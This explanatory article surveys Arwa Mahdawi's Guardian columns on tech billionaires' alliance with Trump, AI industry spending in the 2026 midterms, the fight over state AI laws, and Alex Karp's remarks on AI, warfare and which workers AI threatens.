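# Arwa Mahdawi on tech billionaires, politics and the regulation of AI

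## Mahdawi's column and Silicon Valley's turn to Trump, 2024 to 2025

Arwa Mahdawi is a columnist for the Guardian, a British newspaper with a large American edition. She writes satirical commentary on politics, much of it about gender and power. Her targets include the billionaires who run American technology companies. She argues that a few of them, allied with President Donald Trump, have too much say over artificial intelligence (AI) and the rules for it. She calls them "oligarchs", meaning very rich people who turn wealth into political power.

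Mahdawi is a Palestinian-British writer and brand strategist based in New York, according to her contributor page for The World, an American radio programme. She has also written columns for the World Federation of Advertisers on subjects such as Pride marketing and European rules on environmental claims. According to her RSA speaker profile, she created Rent-A-Minority, a spoof website offering an "Uber for diversity", and wrote *Strong Female Lead*, a book based partly on interviews with women in power.

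Her weekly newsletter column, The Week in Patriarchy, consists of a lead essay followed by short news items. The media directory Journalist.net, on its page *Arwa Mahdawi*, summarises a typical column from June 2026, which begins with "momfluencers" who hand part of the work of parenting to ChatGPT, then covers NASA's all-male Artemis III crew and the criminalisation of LGBTQ+ people in Niger. Mahdawi often starts with something small and ridiculous. In a July 2026 column, she began with defence secretary Pete Hegseth's campaign against beards and went on to argue that Trump's politics prizes branding and loyalty above competence.

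Mahdawi writes as a critic of power and does not claim to be a technical analyst, so readers have to separate her judgements from the facts behind them. In June 2026 she wrote a column on Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, whose fortune had just passed a trillion dollars. She called it "obscene" that the US had produced a trillionaire while so many Americans struggled to afford food and housing. According to The Week's *Elon Musk*, she also pointed out that a trillion dollars would cover spending of $1 million a day for 2,700 years. That calculation is right, since a trillion divided by 365 million is about 2,740, but whether the fortune is obscene is a moral judgement.

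Mahdawi had been writing about Musk for years by then. *Is Elon Musk Going To Turn into the Same Sort of Joke* (Mahdawi, 2022) paired him with Trump in its headline a year and a half before Musk endorsed Trump.

### From Butler to the White House

Musk went further in backing Trump than any other technology executive. FitzGerald, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that Musk had backed the Democratic candidate in every presidential election from 2008 to 2020. Mother Jones' *Why Elon Musk Went Full MAGA* (2024) dates the change to the Covid-19 pandemic, when he turned against lockdowns and vaccine mandates. On 13 July 2024, shortly after a bullet grazed Trump's ear at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, Musk endorsed him on X, which Musk owns. CJR's *Elon Musk is ‘all in, baby’ for Trump* (2024) describes how Musk joined Trump on stage in Butler that October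 and announced that he was "Dark MAGA".

Owners of large companies often back candidates, but Musk also controlled a major channel for political argument. The Guardian's *Musk's new gamble* (2024) called an endorsement from someone in that position unprecedented. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was then still trying not to take sides in elections.

Musk donated close to $300 million to Trump's campaign, according to Michigan Public's *Tech journalist says Trump and Musk intense feud is 'worrisome'* (2025). That wording is loose, because the law limits each donor's gifts to a campaign itself to a few thousand dollars. Most of Musk's money went through America PAC, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz declared for Trump within days of Musk, and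 Andreessen gave millions of dollars to committees supporting him.

In 2022 Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data company Palantir, put $15 million into Protect Ohio Values, a fund backing JD Vance's run for the Senate. Vance had once worked for Thiel at the investment firm Mithril Capital, as Munn (2025) recounts in *Libertarian tech titan Peter Thiel helped make JD Vance*. In 2024 Vance became Trump's running mate. Thiel's contribution was extraordinary for one Senate race. It was far less than Musk spent, but it may have bought more lasting influence.

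Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, endorsed no candidate himself, and in October 2024 he blocked an endorsement by the Washington Post, which he owns. Staff had already drafted an editorial endorsing Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, when Bezos decided that the paper would not run it, according to CJR's *The Washington Post opinion editor approved a Harris endorsement* (2024). He defended the decision in an op-ed, arguing that endorsements create a perception of bias and that newspapers had to win back readers' trust. Berger (2024) quoted his line "complaining is not a strategy" in the headline of *Jeff Bezos defends blocking Washington Post from endorsing a candidate*. The principle is respectable, but critics found it hard to believe because he acted after the editorial was drafted and less than two weeks before the vote.

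After the election, others quickly came round to Trump. Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund. Amazon also took on a $40 million documentary about Melania Trump, which Salon's *Making American oligarchy great again* (2025) treated as a gift to the new president. In the second week of January, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that corporate America needed more "masculine energy". *Mark Zuckerberg says corporate America needs more ‘masculine energy’* (Hinchliffe and Ajemian, 2025) reported the remark alongside the fact that men ran 89% of Fortune 500 companies. Meta had announced policy changes the previous week, including the end of its American fact-checking programme.

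On 20 January 2025, Musk, Bezos, Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, watched Trump's swearing-in from what Common Dreams (2025) called "prime seats", in front of many lawmakers and Trump's cabinet picks. The Intercept's headline (2025) put the combined wealth on display at "Nearly $1 Trillion", while Lehmann (2025), writing in The Nation, put it above $1.2 trillion. Both figures are rough estimates, since they depend on the share prices used and who is counted.

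Trump put Musk, a donor, in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body set up to cut federal spending. Before the inauguration, experts quoted in The Guardian's *Musk’s conflicts of interest as Trump adviser could benefit him, experts warn* (2024) had warned that the post would let him influence policy that could help SpaceX, Tesla and X. By early June 2025 he and Trump were trading threats and insults in public, and in November Fortune carried a report that DOGE had ceased to exist well ahead of schedule.

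The wider alliance survived the quarrel. On 4 September 2025 Trump gave a White House dinner for technology leaders, including Zuckerberg, Pichai, Apple's Tim Cook, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Musk was absent. Bill Gates attended although he had reportedly given about $50 million to a group supporting Harris, so attendance is poor evidence of how a guest voted. That autumn the Washington Post defended Trump's new White House ballroom in an editorial that did not mention that Amazon had helped to pay for it. The paper added the disclosure only after the former news editor Bill Grueskin asked about it, and did not tell readers of the change, according to OPB's *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure* (2025).

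### Why they moved, and who did not

The executives themselves explain their turn to Trump largely in terms of policy. On their podcast in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz objected to President Joe Biden's approach to AI, his regulators' treatment of cryptocurrency firms and his proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they thought would ruin start-ups. Andreessen had written in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it, and on that view any rule that slows American companies looks dangerous. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

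Antitrust is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple all faced federal monopoly cases under Biden, and each had reason to want friendlier officials. But the government filed the Meta case and the first of two Google cases in 2020, under Trump. His second administration took the Meta case to trial in April 2025, despite Meta's donation to his inauguration and Mark Zuckerberg's seat in the rotunda. A judge ruled in Meta's favor that November.

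Musk said that Republicans were "mostly, but not entirely, on the side of merit and freedom". He also had a more personal grievance. In 2021 Biden left Tesla, which has no union, out of a summit on electric vehicles, reportedly in part because of the United Auto Workers. The New Republic's *Stunning Report Reveals How Elon Musk Helped Trump Behind the Scenes*, drawing on the Washington Post, treats the snub as an early turning point. By December 2024 Musk and Bezos, long-standing rivals, were agreeing on X that deregulation and moving workers out of government would greatly increase prosperity. In *The Two Smear Attacks Against Jeff Bezos and His Partner* (2024), the blogger at emptywheel asked whose prosperity they had in mind. The question is fair, but the two men could sincerely believe in deregulation and also profit from it.

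Outside critics disagree about why tech leaders turned to Trump. Noah (2026), in *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, describes counterculture idealists who became monopolists and would sooner wreck democracy than submit to regulation. *Zuckerberg’s talk is macho, but his actions scream cowardice* (2025), a Star Tribune opinion piece, portrays Zuckerberg as changing his positions to please whoever holds power. The second reading fits Zuckerberg better, because Trump had threatened him with life in prison over his conduct in the 2020 election and a company with billions of users has a lot to lose from a hostile president.

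Those who moved to Trump were mainly owners and chief executives, a very small group, so the phrase "Silicon Valley's turn" is also misleading if it suggests a whole industry. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and the investor Vinod Khosla supported Harris, as did hundreds of venture capitalists who signed a public pledge. Even Horowitz said in October 2024 that he would donate to her. Employees of Google, Amazon and Microsoft who made donations gave overwhelmingly to the Democrats. The small number of people who moved helps Mahdawi's argument, which is about what a few people can do with a great deal of money, whether or not their staff agree with them.

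Meanwhile, some people were looking for ways to keep AI out of their lives altogether. In August 2025 Axios' *AI+* (2025) reported on a small but growing circle of artists, philosophers and technologists who wanted "AI-minimal preserves" in private and public life. Collective refusal, which goes beyond the loss of a single customer and targets decisions that customers don't make, had become more visible by late 2026. During nationwide "Walkouts to Freeze AI" on 20 October 2026, protesters took signs into a city council meeting in Memphis, where Musk's AI company has built its largest data centres. A photograph of them accompanies Higdon's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* (2026). A month later Common Dreams' *In Praise of the Typewriter* (2026) argued that "we" can collectively say no to technology we don't want and yes to technology that helps.

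### Whether "oligarch" is the right word

Five days before the inauguration, Biden warned that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America". Poynter (2025) juxtaposed the warning with the seating in the rotunda. In ordinary speech, "oligarch" usually means a Russian businessman who grew rich on state assets in the 1990s, but scholars use the word more broadly. In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters defines oligarchs as people who command personal fortunes large enough to use for political ends, above all to defend the fortunes themselves. By this definition, oligarchs can exist in a working democracy with real elections and free courts, and the US had them long before 2024.

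Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, likewise insists that the term is more than an insult for the very rich. Wealthy Americans had faced few obstacles to buying influence since the Supreme Court began loosening the rules on political money. In January 2025, Müller was struck that Musk and others now put themselves at the centre of campaigns and wanted to govern. He thought this might weaken them, since voters can turn against billionaires they can see.

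It is harder to establish how much influence the money buys. In *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*, the economist Krugman writes that billionaires supplied almost 20% of campaign spending in 2024, and he concludes that much federal policy is now government by and for them. The best-known academic evidence dates from 2014, when Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 policy questions with what different groups of Americans had wanted. They found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none. Later researchers reanalyzed the same data and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine questions in ten. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often. Neither study isolates billionaires, who are too few to show up in an opinion survey.

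People who use the word "oligarchy" sometimes claim too much for their evidence. The essay *The Path to Oligarchic Governance* treats the photographs of the inauguration as stark proof of oligarchic rule, but photographs can prove only that the billionaires had access to Trump. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, gives stronger evidence by listing what technology billionaires have obtained, from corporate tax cuts and favourable trade policies to an AI-driven military. But some items on that list have other origins. The main subsidies for chip makers, for example, come from a law that Biden signed in 2022.

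Mahdawi made her own case in June 2026, in *Think Musk the billionaire was bad? Brace yourself for Musk the trillionaire*. According to the summary on Journalist.net's *Arwa Mahdawi* page, she pointed to Musk's spending for Trump, his direct part in government decisions and the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and warned that unchecked wealth was pushing societies towards oligarchy. Musk was an oligarch by any of these definitions in the first half of 2025, because he had spent a fortune on an election and then held power over agencies that regulated and paid his companies.

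The term fits the others less neatly. In its strict sense, it means that the rich rule, or at least that the ruler cannot easily cross them. But Bezos and Zuckerberg used money and media to stay on good terms with a president who could hurt them. Even Musk, the richest of them, faced threats to his government contracts when he and Trump fell out publicly in 2025, while the others stayed on good terms with Trump.

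## Industry money and the fight over AI law, 2025 to 2026

Mahdawi's warning about oligarchy concerns great wealth in general. AI law is a good test of it because a few people with fortunes in the industry have spent openly to elect the legislators who will write the rules. When Leading the Future, the largest of their political funds, pledged at least $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections, Common Dreams ran the headline *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*. That August the Guardian's editorial board criticised wealthy tech founders for using donations and lobbying to shape particular races, according to a summary in AInauten's *The Guardian view on AI money in US politics*. The editorial gives the newspaper's view, which may differ from Mahdawi's.

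### How the money works

Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed it, and that it would support friendly candidates in both parties. Its stated mission is to "oppose policies that stifle innovation" or that help China overtake America in AI, and to oppose the people who support such policies. It wants one light national standard in place of state rules.

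Federal filings show that by November 2026 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported that the whole network had raised a little over $75 million by June. A handful of people therefore supplied most of the money.

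The super PAC buys ads for or against candidates through two arms, one for Democrats (Think Big) and one for Republicans (American Mission). The Nation (2026) reported that AI groups have been running many broadcast ads that don't mention AI, so voters may never learn what the donors care about.

Leading the Future borrowed its method for choosing races from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and rewarding allies in both parties. The threat of punishment can be enough to influence politicians. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* contrasts ordinary donations, which tend to buy goodwill and a hearing, with this method, in which politicians know that the fund will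 pay for an opponent if they vote the wrong way.

Their win rates make crypto and AI super PACs look more powerful than they are. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its 2026 races. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In April, Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026) reported that AI groups had won nearly every race they had spent on, and the same caution applies to that early record.

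Meta runs its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and Forge the Future. Common Dreams noted that the company used to be cautious about elections and made small donations through a corporate committee. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to spend $65 million. Much of this money is for state races, which makes sense for a company worried about state laws. By August, Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that both sides of the argument over regulation were spending on state races.

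The other side is Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards and whose founders set out to raise $50 million, according to Gizmodo's *The Latest Thing AI Is Accelerating Is How Much U.S. Elections Suck*. It too has an arm for each party. Much of its money comes from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an associated non-profit, on condition that it spend the money on public education about AI, not on elections. Such a restriction has limited force, because a group that gets its education budget from one donor can spend other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action doesn't publish its donors' names. Its co-founder Brad Carson says they include employees of OpenAI and Google, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

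AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by early summer 2026, according to figures from the research group OpenSecrets reported by WYSU (2026). By the election, the total was $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Both figures exclude state races and include spending by Public First, so they don't show how much was spent in favor of deregulation alone. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) finds that AI companies and a few leading executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and non-profits before the midterms. That total also includes donations to both sides of the fight over regulation.

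### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most capable AI models, and resisted the industry's attempts to weaken it. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District, the super PAC Leading the Future made him its main target. The industry had spent $2.4 million against him by April 2026, and Leading the Future's total passed $8.1 million by the Democratic primary in June. Its ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to immigration enforcement, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the super PAC's backers.

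Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Outside spending by all groups passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future could claim Bores's defeat as a victory, but it is hard to credit its money with the result when his supporters in the industry spent nearly twice as much, and the district still chose a nominee who wanted AI safety rules. The race was also an ambiguous warning to other legislators. Those considering an AI bill had learned that it might bring $8 million in hostile advertising, but also that a rival network might pay for their defence.

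### The November results

After June the AI networks largely avoided close contests. Sledge found from federal records that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

Its largest bet on a competitive race failed. American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million in South Carolina to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. In Montana, American Mission spent $590,000 on Aaron Flint, who conceded. The two networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th District, where Think Big spent about $260,000 on the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public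 First's Republican arm spent $857,000 on Scott Singer. In Nebraska, Public First backed Senator Pete Ricketts, who kept his seat, though its $274,000 was a small part of the spending in that race.

*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of their money came from crypto. Democrats won control of Congress, so it was a bad year for Republicans generally, and the defeats of those the groups backed don't prove that AI money puts voters off. The bad year explains the loss in South Carolina less well, because Trump had carried the state by about 18 points in 2024. Andrews had made the data-centre money part of her campaign there. On the same night, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026)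 concludes that anger over data centres helped the Democrats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Attempts to override the states

Leading the Future wants a federal law that would preempt, or override, state law. Since 2025, the industry's allies have tried several times to get Congress to pass one.

House Republicans made the first attempt in May 2025, adding a clause to Trump's budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Fortune (2025) called it a major boon to an industry that had lobbied for light and uniform rules. The House passed the bill on 22 May, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Several Republican senators objected because they feared more deepfakes and lost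 jobs and disliked taking power from the states, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Negotiators discussed a five-year version tied to federal broadband money, but the deal failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) credits the amendment to the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell.

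According to the Center for American Progress, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill that November, and Trump promoted the idea on social media the next day. Congress left it out of the bill, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead.

An executive order can instruct federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state law or forbid a state to enforce one. Trump could, however, make such laws expensive for states to keep. According to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force "whose sole responsibility shall be to challenge State AI laws", and told agencies to look for ways to withhold broadband and other federal money from states with "onerous" ones. He also directed the Federal Trade Commission to argue that existing consumer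 law already preempts certain state AI laws, but a state law stands until a court agrees with such an argument. In a further section of the order, which the Institute for Law & AI analyses, Trump asked two White House officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress, implicitly conceding that the order could not override state laws by itself.

One of those officials was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. He had been lobbying for a moratorium on state laws since the previous year, according to a commentator quoted in The Week's *Trump vs. states*, and he stood beside Trump at the signing. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported that populists in Trump's own movement had sent the White House two alternative drafts that week, without success. For anyone who thinks a few investors have too much say over AI policy,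 this is stronger evidence than any super PAC filing. The California Governor's Office's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) went further and accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates, which is much harder to prove.

In March 2026 the White House published its framework for AI legislation. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that place undue burdens on developers, but its recommendations have no legal force. A few weeks later in The Nation, vanden Heuvel and Nichols (2026) accused Trump of letting the technology industry make the decisions.

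Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December 2026. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the source of much of Public First's money, had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already there, because the government could block a model only by persuading a court that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Support for replacing state rules with federal ones therefore extends well beyond Trump's allies, although *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026) reported that executives disagree about who should regulate advanced AI.

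### What the states passed

At least 38 states had enacted some kind of AI law by late 2025, according to *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Three of the most important state laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In November 2026, the trade news site The Paypers compared the duties these laws impose, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois law when the governor signed it in July.

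| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

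These laws are milder than their sponsors first wanted. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, after much of the industry campaigned against it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after legislators agreed to cut the maximum to $1 million.

### The case for a single rulebook

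The industry's main argument is that a company selling one product across the country should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures. Trump makes the same complaint about "50 discordant" state standards in his order (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, regretted the Senate's vote. He argued that lobbyists are most likely to win anti-competitive rules while a technology is new and poorly understood, so money may also buy regulation that benefits companies large enough to comply. Out of Control's *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws* defends the December order as an attempt to slow the flood of state laws without overreaching.

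The NYU centre agrees that a patchwork of state laws makes compliance difficult, but objects that the order offers no replacement and leaves companies and states uncertain about the law. CSIS, a security think tank, likewise faults the administration for attacking state laws well before a federal framework exists. The complaint about conflicting rules is weakest for the frontier AI laws, which resemble one another and apply to companies that can afford lawyers. It is stronger for smaller firms that must follow different state rules on hiring software or chatbots.

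China requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release and makes companies label AI-generated content. People who argue that regulation would make American developers fall behind China often get this wrong. One commentator in The Week's round-up wrote that China has no restrictions at all on AI development. Badly written state laws could still make American developers lose ground, but publishing a safety framework and reporting accidents cost little compared with what they spend on computing.

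### What the money bought

The industry's donors have not got the federal statute they wanted, which would set light rules and override the states' own. They did best where one person could decide. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's gifts to Trump after the 2024 election brought clear "returns" in influence over policy, and the December order is the best example. But Trump and Sacks may have wanted the order anyway, and nobody can say what Trump would have signed without the gifts. The industry's gains in New York and California also came from the governors' decisions. It did far worse in the Senate and with voters in South Carolina.

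A Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass preemption on Leading the Future's terms in 2027, and Trump can veto anything much stricter. A stalemate would leave the state laws in place, but it would suit some of the donors reasonably well because no federal statute would require frontier developers to have their models tested before release.

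## The March 2026 column on Alex Karp and who should direct AI

Mahdawi wrote a Guardian column about Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, who had told a television audience which voters he expected AI to hurt. AInauten News' *This CEO warns that Democratic voters are most at risk from automation* (2026), a digest with the same headline as the column, dates the column to Saturday 14 March 2026, the month the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws.

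### A warning or a sales pitch

Karp had spoken to the business channel CNBC two days earlier. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Highlights Faster, More Precise Warfare Enabled By AI* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that much of the interview concerned the war against Iran, then two weeks old, and the role of Palantir's software in it. On domestic politics, Karp said that AI "disrupts humanities-trained — largely Democratic — voters, and makes their economic power less", while working-class voters with vocational training, who are often men, gain. Futurism's *Woe Is Men* reported that he also spoke of "highly educated, often female voters" and said that anyone who failed to see the political reality belonged in an "insane asylum".

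Mahdawi asks whether Karp's remark was a warning or a sales pitch. She cites the New Republic for the harsher reading, that Karp, who lives off government contracts, was telling a Republican administration that AI would weaken the Democrats' supporters. A columnist in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also found the remark "shocking but most revealing", and noted that women have gone from less than 47% of students in American universities in 1962 to nearly 60% today. Educated women lean Democratic, so a fall in the value of a degree would hurt Democrats more than Republicans.

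Karp's full remarks sound more like a warning than the clip does. He called AI technologies "dangerous societally" and said the only justification for the risk was that America's adversaries would otherwise build them and rule on their own terms. He aimed the insult about asylums at people who expect disruption on this scale to work out politically. He probably would not have dwelt on the danger if he had merely wanted to please Republicans.

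But Karp can also use such a warning to promote Palantir, because if America has to win an AI race, it needs suppliers, and Palantir is one. Higdon argues that the whole industry uses fantasies of technological dominance to cover weak finances and hold off regulation. Karp could well have meant the warning and also welcomed the publicity. Nothing he said suggests that anyone designed AI to have this effect on voters, though whether he minds the effect is a separate question.

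### Thiel's essay of 2009

Mahdawi connects the remark with an essay that Palantir's co-founder Peter Thiel published in April 2009 in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute. "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," Thiel wrote. He blamed two changes since 1920, the growth in the number of people on welfare and women gaining the vote. He called both groups "notoriously tough for libertarians" and said the changes had made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. His argument looks like a motive for what Karp forecast.

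Critics objected at the time. The Cato Institute's account quotes the writer Michael Lind, who summed up Thiel's view as "one problem with democracy is that women have the right to vote". Thiel replied on 1 May in Cato Unbound's *Your Suffrage Isn’t in Danger. Your Other Rights Are* (2009). He said that he had made a commonplace observation about the gender gap, that it was absurd to suggest women would lose the vote, and that he did not think any class of people should. Anyone who uses the essay against him ought to mention this reply, because it rules out the worst interpretation. But he did not take back his claim that freedom and democracy conflict, and he added that he had little hope that voting would make things better.

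Another part of the essay supports Mahdawi's case better than the line about women, because in it a very rich man openly says that engineers should settle what voters would otherwise decide. Thiel wanted to use technology to escape politics altogether, and suggested the internet, outer space and floating settlements at sea. He described "a deadly race between politics and technology" and thought its outcome might depend on one person who built "the machinery of freedom".

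Connecting Thiel's essay to Karp is still a stretch. Thiel wrote it 17 years before the interview and did not mention AI. The two men also have different politics, and Karp gave money to Joe Biden's re-election campaign in 2024. They have disagreed about whom AI will hurt, too. In *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026), Gioino recalled Thiel's 2024 remark that AI "seems much worse for the math people than the word people", which is close to the opposite of what Karp told CNBC.

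### "An autocrat's dream"

Mahdawi then calls AI "an autocrat's dream". She argues that it makes propaganda cheaper, consent for a war easier to get, and killing faster once the war has begun. She also argues that it gives those in charge a machine to blame for mistakes and oligarchs a chance to weaken voters they dislike. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and some have much more evidence than others.

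The concern about propaganda is well founded but incomplete. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue about politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models changed opinions, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But an opposition party can use the same models just as cheaply. An autocrat gains an advantage only if he or his friends also control what people see, so Musk's ownership of X may matter more than any chatbot.

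The claim about using AI to win consent for war is harder to believe, at least judging by the war under way as Mahdawi wrote. Polls in its first weeks found that more Americans opposed it than supported it. If anyone used AI to persuade the public, it worked poorly, and Trump fought the war anyway.

Mahdawi could cite Palantir's own executives as evidence of faster killing. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on it but declined to renew its contract after its staff protested, and Palantir became a leading supplier. Palantir's Maven Smart System gathers data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one screen, flags possible targets, helps to pair them with weapons and sends the plan to an officer for approval. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using the system had needed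 about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the Iraq war.

Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) describes an interview in which Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, predicted that people would look back on Iran as the first large operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by AI. Karp told CNBC that America was special because of its "lethal capacities", according to the transcript in Grabien's *Palantir CEO*. Both men had a product to promote. When Karp remarked that he had "read" that Palantir was at the core of everything, Gizmodo took it as an indirect boast.

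The reduction in headcount should worry Mahdawi's readers more than the speed, which is useful to any government at war, elected or not. Rulers have always needed large numbers of soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, stall or talk to the press. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, far fewer are in a position to object.

#### The school in Minab

Mahdawi alludes to the bombing of a school when she writes about blaming the machine. On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials put the dead at well over a hundred, most of them children. Many people suspected AI, since American forces were known to be using Maven. But three days before the column appeared, American newspapers reported that military investigators, in a preliminary inquiry, had attributed the strike to planners'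 use of out-of-date intelligence. The school stood on land that had once belonged to the naval base next door.

Those reports did not establish that AI chose the target, but they don't rule out that the software contributed, because a system that speeds up targeting leaves people less time to notice an old mistake. Mahdawi is right that "the computer did it" would be a convenient excuse, but in this case mainly critics of the war blamed the computer, and they drew attention away from the people whose job was to check. Commanders remain legally responsible for the strikes they approve, whatever software they use.

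A writer at Talking Points Memo insists on separating AI itself from the politics forming around it, and thinks AI could transform society on democratic or oligarchic terms, depending on who controls it. Mahdawi's phrase blurs this distinction. Most of the steps in her argument assume a ruler who already controls the army or the media, or can stop an inquiry. Read that way, her argument is about AI in the hands of Trump and his allies, and it is more convincing than a claim that the technology favours autocrats everywhere.

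### Whose jobs AI threatens

The last step of Mahdawi's argument depends on whether Karp is right about who will lose. He is right that office workers are more exposed than factory hands. A Brookings Institution analysis described in Fortune (2026) used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude models and gave full automation twice the weight of human-AI collaboration. In Manhattan, 14% to 19% of workers were in occupations where AI was already carrying out tasks, among the highest scores in the country.

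Karp is also partly right about women. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that in rich countries 9.6% of women's jobs were among those most open to automation, against 3.5% of men's. But most of that gap comes from clerical work. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), counted about 6.1 million Americans who are both highly exposed to AI and badly placed to find other work, and 86% of them are women. They are typically secretaries, receptionists and office clerks. Few fit Karp's picture of the highly educated humanities graduate, and many vote Republican.

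Exposure to AI is also different from losing a job to it. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the damage they found was to young workers, not to office workers as a whole. The occupations that stood out in a 2025 version of the research included software development, where most workers are men and few studied literature. So far this evidence fits Thiel's guess about "math people" at least as well as it fits Karp's.

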